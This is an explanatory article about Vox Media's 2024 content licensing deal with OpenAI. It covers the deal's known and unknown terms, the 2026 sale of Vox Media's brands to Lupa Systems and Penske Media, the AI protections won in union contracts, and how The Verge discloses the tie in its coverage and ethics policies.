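# Vox Media's 2024 OpenAI deal and The Verge's disclosures about it

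## What Vox Media and OpenAI agreed, and what became of the agreement

The Verge is an American technology news site that launched in November 2011. Until 2026 it belonged to Vox Media, a New York publisher whose other titles included Vox, New York Magazine, the food site Eater and the sports network SB Nation. On 29 May 2024 Vox Media announced a licensing deal with OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI could use Vox Media's archives and current articles. In return, Vox Media got money, credit and links inside ChatGPT, and the use of OpenAI's technology in some of its own products. The deal meant that The Verge's parent company was in business with a company The Verge reports on.

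Publishers' deals with OpenAI were already common. The Atlantic announced one on the same day as Vox Media, and OpenAI had earlier signed with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, Dotdash Meredith and News Corp. Two years later, Vox Media sold itself in two parts, and neither buyer mentioned the OpenAI contract when it announced its purchase.

### Training use, display use and fair use

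An AI company can use a news article in two quite different ways, and the Vox Media contract covers both.

Training use means using articles as data from which a model learns. A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The finished model runs without the articles. Whatever a given Verge review contributed is mixed into those numbers with everything else, and the model can answer questions for years without showing or crediting that review.

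Display use happens later, when somebody types in a question. The system searches for current articles on the subject and passes the text of a few to the model, which writes an answer with a summary or quotation, a credit and a link. Readers can see where the answer came from and click through. The articles don't become part of the model, and OpenAI can stop fetching a publisher's articles immediately if it has to. But removing a publisher's archive from a trained model is difficult, and the sure way to do it is to train a new model without that archive.

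Whether an AI company needs permission depends largely on fair use, the US copyright doctrine that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent. A judge weighs four things: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the use's effect on the market for the original. AI companies defend training as fair use. Display use raises a somewhat different problem, because a good summary may replace a visit to the article, which bears directly on the market for the original.

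Pam Wasserstein, then Vox Media's president, explained the deal to staff in a memo that VentureBeat (2024) printed in full. She wrote that the company believed scraping its sites to train AI models without permission violated both copyright law and the sites' terms of use. OpenAI was about to pay for something that AI companies generally say they may do for free. A licensing deal lets both sides avoid that dispute, since the publisher gets paid without having to win in court and the AI company has permission whatever a court might later decide. The Verge's news story about its parent company, *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign content deals with OpenAI*, described the deals as apparently protecting OpenAI from copyright lawsuits like the one The New York Times had already filed.

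### Who gives what to whom

The main public document is the press release that Vox Media issued on 29 May and OpenAI reposted on its site as *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024). The contract has never been made public, so its terms have to be pieced together from the release, Wasserstein's memo and a few news stories.

The deal gives OpenAI access to Vox Media's archives for training. Vox Media said in its announcement that OpenAI would "enhance its technology with Vox Media's archives", without using the word "training". Axios, which broke the news of both deals in *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI may license the archived content to train its AI models. The archive could be large, since New York Magazine alone has been publishing since 1968, but the announcement does not specify how far back the licensed material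 goes. Lauren Starke, a Vox Media spokesperson, told The Verge that the company would begin sharing content in the coming weeks.

In return, OpenAI pays Vox Media. Wasserstein told staff in a memo that the partnership ensured Vox Media "is compensated for OpenAI's use of our published content", but she didn't say how much, or how the payment divides between training use and display use. The announcement doesn't mention money, only that the agreement "recognizes the value" of Vox Media's work and intellectual property. Axios wrote that it was safe to assume the publishers would get something.

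OpenAI also receives Vox Media's current articles for display in ChatGPT, which can draw on them to answer questions. Vox Media gets a credit and a link that some readers may follow, which the announcement calls brand attribution and audience referrals. The company put ChatGPT's audience at 100 million users. Wasserstein wrote in her memo that the contract also limits how much of a summary ChatGPT may show, a term missing from the press release. This could be one of the contract's more valuable clauses for a publisher that depends on visits, since readers may have less reason to click after a long summary. But she gave no figure, so outsiders can't check whether ChatGPT stays within the limit.

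Wasserstein described attribution and links as applying "when ChatGPT displays or references our published work". That wording fits cases where ChatGPT displays an article. If the model answers only from what it learned in training, there is no displayed article to credit, and neither the memo nor the announcement includes a promise of a link in that case.

In the last part of the agreement, OpenAI supplies technology that Vox Media uses to build products for readers, advertisers and its staff. Wasserstein wrote that the deal put the company "among the first in line" for certain OpenAI products. Two existing Vox Media tools would benefit, according to the announcement.

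One is the Gift Scout, a search tool on The Strategist, New York Magazine's shopping recommendation site. It suggests gifts from the products that The Strategist's writers have endorsed. Vox Media called it an affiliate commerce product, meaning that the publisher typically earns a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. The other is Forte, an advertising data platform that Vox Media launched in 2019. Forte uses first-party data, which is information that a publisher gathers from readers on its own sites. Advertisers use it to target particular groups of readers on Vox Media's sites and across Concert, the company's ad marketplace. Vox Media claimed that ads targeted with Forte performed twice as well as ads targeted with other data. OpenAI's technology was supposed to improve the targeting further and help advertisers tune their ads.

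Both tools predated the deal. The announcement said Vox Media would continue to enhance the Gift Scout, which already used OpenAI tools, and Wasserstein listed both the Gift Scout and AI features for Forte among things the company had already developed. The announcement gave no launch dates or targets and named no new product, so there is little to measure delivery against. Forte was still operating in June 2026, when Penske Media, the publisher of Variety and Rolling Stone, bought it along with The Verge and other Vox Media properties. The Strategist was still operating the following month. The companies' sale announcements do not describe what OpenAI's technology had added to either one.

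It is also unclear what, if anything, Vox Media paid for the technology. OpenAI might have supplied it free, at a discount, or in place of part of the cash. The announcement does not address whether any reader data in Forte passes through OpenAI's systems.

### The terms that never came out

Starke declined to tell The Verge the terms, and the price has stayed private. For comparison, The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, estimated News Corp's agreement with OpenAI at $250 million over five years, while the Financial Times deal was reportedly worth $5 million to $10 million. Taken at face value, these figures make the News Corp deal worth 25 to 50 times as much as the Financial Times deal.

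Vox Media's price may well fall within that range, but the range is too wide to be much use, and its two figures are hard to compare. One is a five-year total. The Verge gave no period for the other, so it could be a yearly fee or a sum for the whole term. Both are press estimates, not disclosed prices. The publishers' catalogs also differ. The Verge observed that prices seemed to vary with the number of publications in a deal, and by that measure Vox Media, with more than a dozen major brands, looks closer to News Corp than to a single newspaper. But OpenAI may value a cooking site and a financial daily differently, which a count of titles doesn't reflect.

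Another reason to doubt the comparison with News Corp is that a publisher's price depends partly on what it could win by suing. Axios pointed out that News Corp holds copyright registrations that it could use to claim statutory damages. US law sets these damages for each infringed work, so the owner needn't prove what the copying cost. A publisher with many registrations can therefore threaten to claim much more. Reporters covering Vox Media's deal didn't say how many registrations the company held in 2024.

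Axios reported that the partnership was a multi-year one, but the announcement doesn't give its length. A two-year contract would have expired at the end of May 2026, while a five-year contract, the length of News Corp's deal, would run until 2029. It is unknown whether the contract renews automatically or which party can choose to renew it.

Wasserstein's memo to staff suggests that Vox Media stayed free to license the same work to other AI companies. She wrote that the company would "continue to evaluate options in this area", including "additional partnerships". The contract could still contain restrictions that she had no reason to mention to staff.

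The most important unknown may be what happens to OpenAI's models when the deal ends. OpenAI can stop displaying Vox Media's work, but it may already have a model that learned from the archives. The contract might let OpenAI keep using that model indefinitely, let it keep the model but exclude the archives from later ones, or, less plausibly given the cost, require it to retire the model. If OpenAI keeps the model, Vox Media sold something permanent for a few years of payments, and the price ought to reflect that. It is also unclear whether Vox Media gave up any claim over articles that OpenAI might have used before May 2024. Staff had no say in any of these terms, and their unions complained that the company had not told them about the deal beforehand.

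### The break-up of Vox Media

The OpenAI deal came at a difficult time for Vox Media. *What Remains Of Vox Media Is Getting Bought By Penske Media Corp*, an article in the trade publication AdExchanger, lists the deal among several attempts to win back revenue that the company was losing as Google sent it fewer readers. Other attempts included subscription paywalls and a push into video and audio. Vox Media laid off staff repeatedly from December 2024 to January 2026, and it sold Polygon, its video game site, in 2025. Investors had valued the company at as much as $1 billion in 2015.

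In May 2026, James Murdoch, the younger son of Rupert Murdoch, agreed to buy New York Magazine, the Vox Media Podcast Network and Vox through his holding company, Lupa Systems. Fortune (2026) called the purchase a major move toward a media empire of his own. According to TheWrap's *James Murdoch’s $300 Million Vox and New York Magazine Deal*, he paid over $300 million for roughly half of Vox Media, and by 7 July the Federal Trade Commission had cleared the purchase by ending its waiting period early. The sale closed the next day. Lupa Systems (2026) announced that the three divisions would operate as a new subsidiary under the Vox Media name, with Jim Bankoff, who had run the old company, as chief executive. The sale included the Strategist, which is part of New York Magazine, and its Gift Scout.

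The name "Vox Media" can therefore be misleading. When the company signed with OpenAI in 2024, it owned The Verge. The current Vox Media is smaller, and The Verge is not among its three divisions.

The Verge went into the remaining half, which had the working name RemainCo. Roush (2026), in *The Verge’s Patel is seeking a buyer*, relayed a report by Oliver Darcy of the media newsletter Status that Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, had spent the week meeting investors in search of a separate owner for the site. Bankoff had told staff there were no plans to separate the remaining brands, and Jay Penske, the head of Penske Media, reportedly wanted all of them or none.

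On 18 June 2026 Penske Media announced that it had agreed to acquire The Verge, Eater, SB Nation, Popsugar, The Dodo, Punch and Thrillist, along with Concert and Forte. Penske was already Vox Media's largest shareholder, having invested $100 million in 2023 for a stake of about 20 percent. The acquired businesses were to join Penske's existing magazines and trade papers in a new subsidiary, PMX, led by Ryan Pauley, until then president of Vox Media. The old Vox Media shareholders keep a minority stake in PMX. Neither side published a price.

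The second sale has very likely closed, but none of the accounts cited here gives a closing date to set beside Lupa's. On the day of the announcement, the trade site Barrett Media called the sale complete, and TheWrap's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* also treated it as done. Same-day stories aren't good evidence of closing, because reporters often write "acquired" when the parties have only signed, and on 7 July TheWrap still described Penske's purchase as in the future. As late as 19 October, Guaglione (2026), in *The Verge switches up its audience team to prepare for Google Zero*, described the site as "Vox Media-owned". The new Vox Media can't be the owner, and the phrase is probably a leftover, since PMX now operates The Verge.

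### Who holds the contract now

Neither Lupa's press release nor Penske's mentions OpenAI. The trade coverage of the sales doesn't identify a new holder of the contract, and AdExchanger mentions the licensing deal only as something the old company had tried. No public source establishes whether the contract was still in effect when the company broke up, or whether the parties have since renewed it, split it between the two buyers or ended it.

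Neither buyer is the obvious successor to the agreement. Lupa now owns the licensed archives of New York Magazine and Vox, and Penske owns those of The Verge and Eater. The product work is also split, with the Gift Scout going to one owner and Forte to the other. The sellers could have assigned the whole contract to one buyer, or OpenAI could have signed a new agreement with each. The contract may also have had a short term that ended around the time of the sales.

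The permission Vox Media had already granted is the part of the agreement most likely to have survived. Under US copyright law, a written, signed, non-exclusive license generally binds whoever later buys the copyright, so a sale would not by itself have ended OpenAI's right to use old Verge articles while the license lasted. Whether Penske has to supply new articles, and whether it gets paid for them, depends on whether it took over the contract.

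Penske's record is only weak evidence of whether it has a deal with OpenAI. The company sued Google in September 2025 over AI-written summaries of its journalism, and AdExchanger inferred that it was less interested in licensing deals than Vox Media had been. A judge has since dismissed that suit, as Tobitt (2026) reported on 1 October in *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*. But a publisher that sues one company for using its work without payment may still accept payment from another, and Wasserstein's memo had left open both lawsuits and partnerships. A notice in The Verge that its parent company has a deal with OpenAI was accurate in 2024, but is accurate today only if Penske has one.

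## How staff and unions responded

Vox Media's journalists learned of the OpenAI deal on 29 May 2024, the day the company announced it. The Vox Media Union, a unit of the Writers Guild of America East, represents editorial staff at The Verge, Vox, Eater, SB Nation and several smaller sites. New York Magazine's staff have a separate union within the NewsGuild of New York. Both unions objected within two days. Over the following year they raised their concerns in separate contract negotiations and won limits on how the company could use AI in its newsrooms. Neither has announced winning a share of the money from OpenAI or a say over which articles OpenAI gets.

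### The union statements

The Vox Media Union issued its statement together with the unions at Thrillist and The Dodo, two Vox Media sites that had separate contracts at the time. The unions wrote that the company had informed members of the deal "without warning" and that they had "serious concerns" about a partnership that "could adversely impact members of our union". They also raised "well-documented ethical and environmental concerns" about generative AI. Slashdot's *Journalists 'Deeply Troubled' By OpenAI's Content Deals With Vox, The Atlantic* reproduces these passages from a report by Ars Technica. The unions don't explain in them what harm they expected.

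In its 4 June report on the reaction, Axios (2024) recalled that G/O Media had laid off staff days after announcing plans to use AI in stories. Staff at CNET had voted to unionize after an AI publishing experiment there became notorious for its errors. But Axios noted that the AI deals so far were mostly licensing agreements, which didn't outline changes to newsroom structure or staff. The unions probably worried less about the sale of old articles than about what Vox Media might do next with OpenAI's technology.

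The New York Magazine Union's *Statement* (2024), dated 31 May, says the union gave Vox Media a proposal on AI in March, at the start of talks on a new contract. The union wanted standards that would let journalists use the technology while protecting the integrity of their work. Members kept asking for a response for more than two months and got "only excuses and delays". The company then announced a partnership with OpenAI that none of them had known was under consideration. The union didn't ask Vox Media to cancel the deal, but it said it would demand details as the talks went on.

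This is only the union's account of the talks. The deal gave Vox Media OpenAI's technology for its own products, including some for staff, so it would have been hard for the company to argue that the deal concerned only the sale of finished articles and was separate from the union's proposal on how journalists use AI at work. Companies rarely arrange a multi-year contract in a few days, so Vox Media was very likely talking to OpenAI while the union waited.

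### Individual journalists

Verge editor Tom Warren posted about what the deal covered. The journalists whose reactions appear in Slashdot's extract all worked outside The Verge. Bryan Walsh of Vox and Damon Beres of The Atlantic wrote critical essays for their own publications, and Vox reporter Kelsey Piper posted on X. The union spoke for Verge writers in its statement, but there is little public evidence of their individual views.

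Piper had more reason than most to worry about interference. Earlier that month she had exposed the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she described terms that barred former employees from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose vested equity likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI changed its policy after the story came out, before it became her employer's business partner.

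Piper wrote that she was "very frustrated" that the company had announced the deal without consulting its writers. But she said she had "very strong assurances in writing" from Vox's editor-in-chief that the editor wanted more coverage like that of the previous two weeks and would never interfere in it. She added that she would quit if that turned out to be false.

The editor's written promise has some value because a reporter has made it public. Breaking it would be embarrassing, and Vox would lose a prominent writer. But the promise came from one editor and covered only one site, and a later editor or owner could take a different view. It didn't cover The Verge, where editor-in-chief Nilay Patel made his own statement about independence.

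### Management's reply

Pam Wasserstein's memo gave staff their fullest explanation of the deal but left out the price. Vox Media does not appear to have publicly answered either union's statement, and there is no public sign that it later showed the unions the contract. The New York Magazine Union has not published the details it demanded, if it received them.

### The strike threat of 2025

Relations between the Vox Media Union and the company were poor as the union's contract neared its expiry on 12 June 2025. About a month before that date, Vox Media sold Polygon, and more than 20 of the site's staff lost their jobs. In TheWrap's *WGA Slams Polygon Layoffs, Valnet Acquisition Amid Vox Media Contract Negotiations*, a union spokesperson called this the fifth round of layoffs in six months. Two weeks later, in the Writers Guild of America East's *Statement on Vox Media Union’s Contract Expiring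 in 30 Days* (2025), members said the company had "repeatedly stonewalled us". Their demands included "critical AI protections", better pay, severance and a fairer layoff process.

On 3 June the union delivered a strike pledge signed by 95 percent of its 250 members. The Writers Guild of America East's *Vox Media Union Workers Deliver Strike Pledge to Management* (2025) gives the full text. On AI, the signatories demanded "language that firmly ensures we will not be displaced". Eight unions of professional athletes, including those of Major League Baseball and the National Football League, issued a statement in support, calling on Vox Media to protect its journalists from replacement by AI. The company declined to comment, according to TheWrap's *Vox Media Union Pledges to Strike Without New Deal Addressing AI*.

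The 2025 pledge mentions neither OpenAI nor licensing, and AI was one of several demands. The Writers Guild of America East's *Vox Media Union*, a history of the unit, records that the same share of members, 95 percent, signed a strike pledge in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The demands it lists from that year were about pay and what would happen if the company changed hands. The 2025 figure is therefore better evidence that the union was well organized than that its members felt strongly about OpenAI.

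On 12 June, 90 percent of the unit voted to authorize a strike (Writers Guild of America East, *Vox Media Union Authorize Strike*, 2025). The two sides reached a tentative agreement at 5 a.m. the next day, and the union called off the strike.

### What the contract provides on AI

Writers Guild of America East members at Vox Media unanimously approved a new three-year contract, and the union announced the result on 27 June 2025. Its summary, *WGA East Members at Vox Media Ratify New Union Contract* (2025), describes what the union won on generative AI.

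The job protection is narrower than the pledge had demanded. Vox Media may not lay anyone off "solely" because of generative AI. If it closed a copy desk and cited both falling advertising revenue and new editing software, it could argue that AI was not the sole cause. The company had repeatedly cut staff to save money, so it would usually have a second reason to offer. The NewsGuild had already negotiated stronger wording at Ziff Davis, the owner of Mashable and PC Mag. Nieman Lab, Harvard's journalism site, reported that the tentative contract there barred any layoff or cut in base salary "as a result of" the publications' use of generative AI.

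The union also won reasonable advance notice of any new tool or system that will meaningfully affect employees. This only partly answers the May 2024 complaint, because the notice applies to the "actual implementation" of a tool. If Vox Media signed another licensing deal and handed over its archives without introducing a tool, it might not owe staff any warning under this clause. It would owe them notice if it then used the partner's technology to build something that changed their jobs.

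Material made with generative AI has to go through normal editorial review, and the company must tell the public that it used AI. There are also protections against digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance.

The Writers Guild of America East's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2025) with Vox Media allows staff, including Verge reporters, to decline a byline on any piece, whether or not it was made with generative AI. They must normally do so before the piece is final. A writer who learns only after publication that generative AI was used in a story can still ask for the credit to be changed, and the company must then make its best commercially reasonable efforts to change it. The union's summary of the contract lists no right to keep an article out of OpenAI's training data.

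### Licensing money and information

Vox Media owns what its staff write for it, and the contract lets it decide how to exploit that work. But if the company sells a third party the right to make something new from a specific article, such as a film or a book, the employees who contributed significantly to the article split 4 percent of the price, up to $75,000. They split half as much if the main author has left the company by the time of the sale.

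OpenAI's payments almost certainly fall outside this arrangement, because they license a whole archive rather than buy the rights to a specific piece. Under the same part of the contract, the company owes writers nothing extra when their work reappears on another site or app, even in edited form. That wording describes display in ChatGPT quite well. It fits training less well, but training doesn't resemble a film made from one feature either. The union's list of gains doesn't mention licensing revenue, which the union would have had every reason to advertise. There is also no public record of Vox Media sharing the money voluntarily.

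The union's contract requires Vox Media to disclose to the union "the existence of" new ongoing syndication agreements, in which a publisher supplies its articles to other outlets. The union could argue that a continuing supply of articles to ChatGPT is a form of syndication. Even if it won that argument, the company would have to reveal only that the deal existed, not its price or conditions.

### Protection from a business partner's pressure

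The clauses most relevant to a Verge reporter who covers OpenAI may be ones that don't mention AI. The article on editorial standards bars the chief executive and publishers from killing, removing or altering a story because a third party asked for it on business grounds, except for legal compliance and "use considerations". The company also may not move a reporter to a different beat "based solely on a request" from an advertiser, sponsor, outside investor or subject of the reporter's coverage. OpenAI therefore could not have a critical reporter who covers it reassigned just by asking.

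These rules make part of what Piper was promised a contractual right, at The Verge as well as Vox. However, the chief executive can still make publishing decisions for "legitimate business considerations". An executive who kills a story at OpenAI's request breaks the contract, but one who kills it unprompted to protect the partnership might not.

### New York Magazine's agreement

The New York Magazine Union had reached a tentative three-year agreement four months earlier, after 97 percent of members pledged to walk out, according to NewsGuild of NY's *Walkout Averted* (2025), dated 11 February. Members were due to vote on it later that month. The union had concentrated on contract language on AI after the OpenAI deal, according to a Hollywood Reporter story excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2025).

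Its members accepted the same "solely" wording on layoffs, but they also got four extra weeks of severance for anyone laid off partly because of AI. The protection therefore depends less on proving that AI was the only cause, although someone still has to establish that it played a part.

| | Vox Media Union, June 2025 | New York Magazine Union, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | None solely because of generative AI | None due solely to AI |
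| Severance | At least 12 weeks, after two weeks' paid notice | Four extra weeks if AI is part of the reason |
| Openness about AI use | Public disclosure of AI-generated material | Commitment to transparency about editorial use |
| New tools | Reasonable advance notice | Not in the union's summary |
| Credits | Right to decline where the company used generative AI | Not in the union's summary |
| Voice and likeness | Protection against digital replicas | Protection of editorial voices and likenesses |
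| Licensing revenue | Not in the union's summary | Not in the union's summary |

### The contracts under new owners

The 2026 sales split the Vox Media Union's members between two employers. Members at Vox and the podcast network now work for Lupa Systems, and members at The Verge and the unit's other sites work for Penske Media. The union's contract was meant to last until 2028, but it is not publicly known whether it binds either buyer.

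Whether union contracts survive each sale depends partly on its form. Under US labor law, a company's union contracts generally stay in force when someone buys its shares. A buyer who takes only the assets and hires mostly the old staff usually has to bargain with their union but can refuse the old contract. Unions therefore ask for a successorship clause, which obliges the seller to make any buyer accept the existing terms. The Vox Media Union demanded one in 2022, but no such clause appears in its list of what it won that year or in its summary of the 2025 contract.

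Vox.com, now under Lupa, laid off four employees on 20 August 2026 as it narrowed its coverage to five areas, according to Katz (2026), in *Vox.com Lays Off 4 Employees After Murdoch Acquisition*. A source told Katz that the cuts were unrelated to the change of owner. The union contract treats a job lost through a change in editorial direction as a layoff with severance, so any union members among the four should have received at least 12 weeks' pay if the contract still applied.

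## How The Verge tells readers about the deal

On the day Vox Media announced its deal with OpenAI, Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, posted that the newsroom was independent of the company's business and that it would "figure out some disclosure language". The Verge evidently had no wording ready, which fits the unions' complaint that nobody had warned them. Readers can look for a disclosure in a story more easily than they can check a newsroom's independence, which depends on conversations they never hear.

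### The first news story

The Verge reported the deal that day, together with The Atlantic's. It identified Vox Media as its parent company in the second sentence and later listed its own articles among the material going to OpenAI. The reporter asked Vox Media for the terms and reported that the company declined to disclose them. In the subheading, The Verge described OpenAI as trying to "lock down training data — and avoid lawsuits", which is less flattering than anything in Vox Media's announcement.

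The story includes no comment from Patel or any other Verge editor on how the site would cover OpenAI from then on. The same day, Aftermath, a video game site run by its own writers, published *Media Companies Like Vox Are Feeding Their Journalists’ Work*, an attack on the deals. It complained that The Verge seemed to be "reporting on another outlet entirely".

That is only partly fair. Reporters who cover their own employer usually make a point of writing with detachment, and The Verge stated its tie to Vox Media prominently. But it presented the tie as a detail of the news, not as something that might affect how readers judged its OpenAI coverage. The VentureBeat reporter who covered the same story had a much weaker tie, having worked for both publishers years earlier, but still added a sentence labeled "Disclosure".

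### How later stories mention the tie

Patel returned to the subject in July 2024 on Decoder, The Verge's interview podcast, with The Atlantic's chief executive, Nick Thompson, as his guest. He said in his introduction that the companies making such deals included "notably Vox Media, the company that I work for" (Decoder, 2024). In The Verge's notes for the episode, he went further than most disclosures do and raised a general sense that AI companies get far more from these deals than they give.

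The Verge's news stories mention the deal in a few words. In December 2024, Roth's *OpenAI strikes content deal with Tom’s Guide owner Future* reported on another publisher's agreement. Its second paragraph lists earlier deals, "in addition to The Verge's parent company Vox Media". Four months later, Roth's *IGN and CNET owner Ziff Davis sues OpenAI* covered a copyright suit. Its third paragraph has a similar list, "including The Verge parent company Vox Media", followed by a list of publishers that are suing.

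Any reporter listing OpenAI's main deals with publishers would probably include Vox Media's, no matter who owned The Verge. The words "parent company" make the mention a disclosure. Readers are more likely to see it in the body of a story than in a footer, but someone skimming could take it for trivia, and Roth didn't add that the newsroom had no part in the deal.

She also left out the deal's price, which The Verge didn't know, and its rough length, which Axios had reported. Neither story mentions that Vox Media gets OpenAI's technology as well as money.

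Even with a fuller notice, readers of a story about a copyright suit might not know which way to suspect a bias, because Vox Media had reasons to favor either side. OpenAI pays Vox Media, so Vox Media might want OpenAI to prosper. But if Ziff Davis won a ruling that training AI on copyrighted work requires permission, Vox Media could probably charge more for its next contract.

The Verge seems most likely to mention the deal in stories that are partly about publishers' deals. In March 2026 Hayden Field, its senior AI reporter, wrote a long article about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*. The article's text doesn't mention the Vox Media deal, but The Verge may have disclosed it in a separate box on the page, which wouldn't be part of that text.

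A Decoder episode from summer 2026 is a more surprising case because it was about conflicts of interest in journalism. In The Verge's *It's about ethics in journalism, with Ben Smith*, Patel talked with Smith, the editor-in-chief of the news company Semafor. Patel brought up TBPN, a talk show that covers OpenAI and now belongs to it, and complained about platforms that take publishers' work for free and may train AI on it. He also recalled that The Verge used to disclose "all the time" that Comcast was an investor in Vox Media, but he didn't mention Vox Media's deal with OpenAI.

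These few pieces can't show how often The Verge discloses the deal. To measure that, someone would have to take a defined sample, such as every Verge story published over six months with OpenAI in its headline, and check each live page for a disclosure, including in boxes and footers.

The words "parent company Vox Media" have been inaccurate since the 2026 sale. It is unclear what The Verge now writes instead, or whether it still mentions the deal. Dropping the notice would be hard to justify while OpenAI may still hold a license to old Verge articles. To be accurate, The Verge could write that its former owner licensed its work to OpenAI in 2024 and state whether Penske has its own deal.

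### What the ethics statement requires

"We are selling you this policy that we can't be bought," Patel told Smith, describing what The Verge offers its audience. The policy is public, but The Verge's *Ethics Statement* did not name OpenAI in April 2025, nearly a year into the deal. Several clauses cover similar situations but don't quite apply to the deal.

Verge journalists may not accept anything of value, including discounted services, from companies they cover. The rule applies to editorial staff, not to The Verge's owner, Vox Media, which took money and technology from OpenAI. It could become relevant if Verge journalists used OpenAI tools that Vox Media had received free or at a discount through the deal, but there is no public sign that they did.

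The Verge also describes a strict wall between its editorial team and its parent company's advertising teams. As written, this policy doesn't cover the executives who license an archive, because they aren't selling advertising. A ban on reporters covering companies where they have a "personal conflict" doesn't apply to the OpenAI deal either, because the contract is their employer's.

The clause on investors comes closer to covering the deal. The Verge promises to remind readers of the relationship when it writes directly about a major investor in Vox Media. OpenAI is a customer of Vox Media, not an investor, so the promise doesn't apply to it. Khosla Ventures, which The Verge listed among Vox Media's investors, was also an early backer of OpenAI. The Verge promised total independence when its work touches on things its investors invest in, which would include OpenAI, but it promised a reminder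 only in stories about the investors themselves.

Vox Media called the OpenAI deal a partnership, and the April 2025 statement had a section on partnerships. In that section, The Verge promised to add a disclosure to content that Vox Media's partnerships team made as part of a partnership and published on an editorial site. That promise doesn't cover a Verge reporter's own story about OpenAI.

The best argument that The Verge has to disclose the deal comes from the code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American professional body, which The Verge uses as a baseline for its staff. Under that code, journalists should avoid conflicts of interest, real or perceived, and disclose the ones they can't avoid. Verge reporters can't cancel their owner's contract, and Aftermath's reaction is evidence that at least some readers perceive a conflict. On this reading, The Verge ought to disclose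 the deal whenever it covers OpenAI in any depth. But the code is voluntary, and it doesn't specify where the notice should go or whether a passing mention of OpenAI calls for one.

By December 2025, The Verge's *Ethics Statement* no longer had the partnerships section or the investors' names, so readers could not have found the Khosla link there. It now said that Vox Media's investors "in no way influence" The Verge's editorial product, and it still didn't mention OpenAI.

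The new version requires outside contributors to disclose all potential conflicts of interest in every story, so a freelancer who had done paid work for OpenAI would have to tell readers each time. The Verge also stated that all stories with affiliate links contain a clear notice. It could have written an equally definite rule for its owner's contract with OpenAI.

### Rules at Vox and Platformer

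Vox's guidelines, dated July 2026, have a similar gap. Vox (2026) promises a disclosure when it covers a company with which it has a current grant or investment relationship, but a licensing deal is neither. It lists advertising, membership and philanthropic grants as its sources of revenue and leaves out licensing. It discloses other conflicts "when editorially appropriate", so an editor has to decide whether to disclose them.

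Casey Newton, who worked at Vox Media until 2020, has a much more specific rule at Platformer, his technology newsletter. His fiancé is a software engineer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In Platformer's *Ethics policy*, updated in February 2026, Newton commits to linking to a disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry at large, even when the column never mentions Anthropic. This makes sense because a story that damages a rival can help Anthropic as much as a flattering story about Anthropic.

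Newton also has stock options in Vox Media. He discloses them when he writes about Vox or The Verge as institutions. He links to their stories on most days and doesn't disclose the options every time, which seems sensible for passing mentions.

If The Verge adopted the rule Newton applies to Anthropic, Field's Pentagon story would open with a link to a disclosure, and so would stories about Google's or Anthropic's models. But readers may stop noticing a line that appears on every AI story. A marriage is also a closer tie than an employer's contract, so The Verge could reasonably adopt a narrower rule. Requiring disclosure on stories mainly about OpenAI, its direct rivals or AI copyright would include most of the cases that matter.

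### Aftermath's objection

Aftermath criticised more than the wording of The Verge's disclosure. Its writer accepted that people at The Verge do great work and noted that Damon Beres of The Atlantic had already attacked his own employer's deal in print, but argued that this doesn't restore trust, because OpenAI has paid the owner. Whenever a journalist at one of these sites writes about AI, the writer said, readers will imagine Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, standing behind the journalist "with a big novelty cheque". Aftermath treats ethics and the appearance of ethics as often the same thing.

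Aftermath doesn't claim that anybody changed a story. Its argument is about what readers can reasonably believe. Readers can't tell whether an editor quietly softened an article, so the payment justifies some suspicion. But the same reasoning would discredit any news site that sells advertising to companies it covers, which includes a large part of the press. Aftermath may be willing to accept that, since it ends by recommending 404 Media and Defector, two sites that their journalists own.

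Patel answered that the people who sign the contracts don't run the newsroom. Some written protections support this. Since June 2025, the union's contract has barred executives from killing a story because a business partner asked, and Kelsey Piper at Vox had written assurances from her editor.

Separation protects well against direct orders, but less well against pressure that journalists feel without anyone applying it. Patel gave Smith an example from his own career. At the Code Conference, a technology event, he knew that people were probably buying tickets to see particular chief executives on stage, and he used to wonder what would happen if he published an investigation of one of them the day before. He said this "was never actually a problem" but was "always in my mind".

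A reporter could have a similar thought about OpenAI even if management said nothing. The temptation is probably weaker than it was at the conference, though, because Verge reporters don't need OpenAI's payments for their own work to succeed, and they presumably don't know how big the payments are.

### What the Pentagon story can prove

Field's March 2026 article is strong evidence against the crudest kind of influence. OpenAI announced its contract with the Defense Department on 27 February, after the department's talks with Anthropic broke down. Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human oversight, and Altman claimed that OpenAI's contract kept the same limits.

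Field reported, citing a source familiar with the negotiations, that the Pentagon had not backed down and that OpenAI had accepted "any lawful use" of its technology. She found that the terms OpenAI had made public relied on existing laws, under which US agencies had previously run mass surveillance programs. A former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team told her that the company's wording was not a complete prohibition. Field included OpenAI's denial, and The Verge used the word "caved" in the headline. The Verge would not have published this article if its newsroom had orders to protect OpenAI.

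But many others criticized the contract too. The Intercept (2026), which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, warned its readers not to expect any proof that the company had secured the limits it claimed. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that by 3 March Altman was renegotiating a deal he called "opportunistic and sloppy". Field doesn't mention the renegotiation, so she probably published before Altman backed down. Even so, ignoring or softening such a big story would have embarrassed The Verge.

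The deal could more easily influence stories that no other outlet has. An editor might not pursue a tip about OpenAI or might postpone a feature, and a reviewer might give a new product the benefit of the doubt. Readers would have trouble detecting this because they see only what The Verge publishes. Counting critical stories doesn't solve the problem, because coverage can grow harsher when a company behaves worse and still be milder than it would have been without a deal. The deal could also have the opposite effect if reporters are especially hard on OpenAI to prove their independence.

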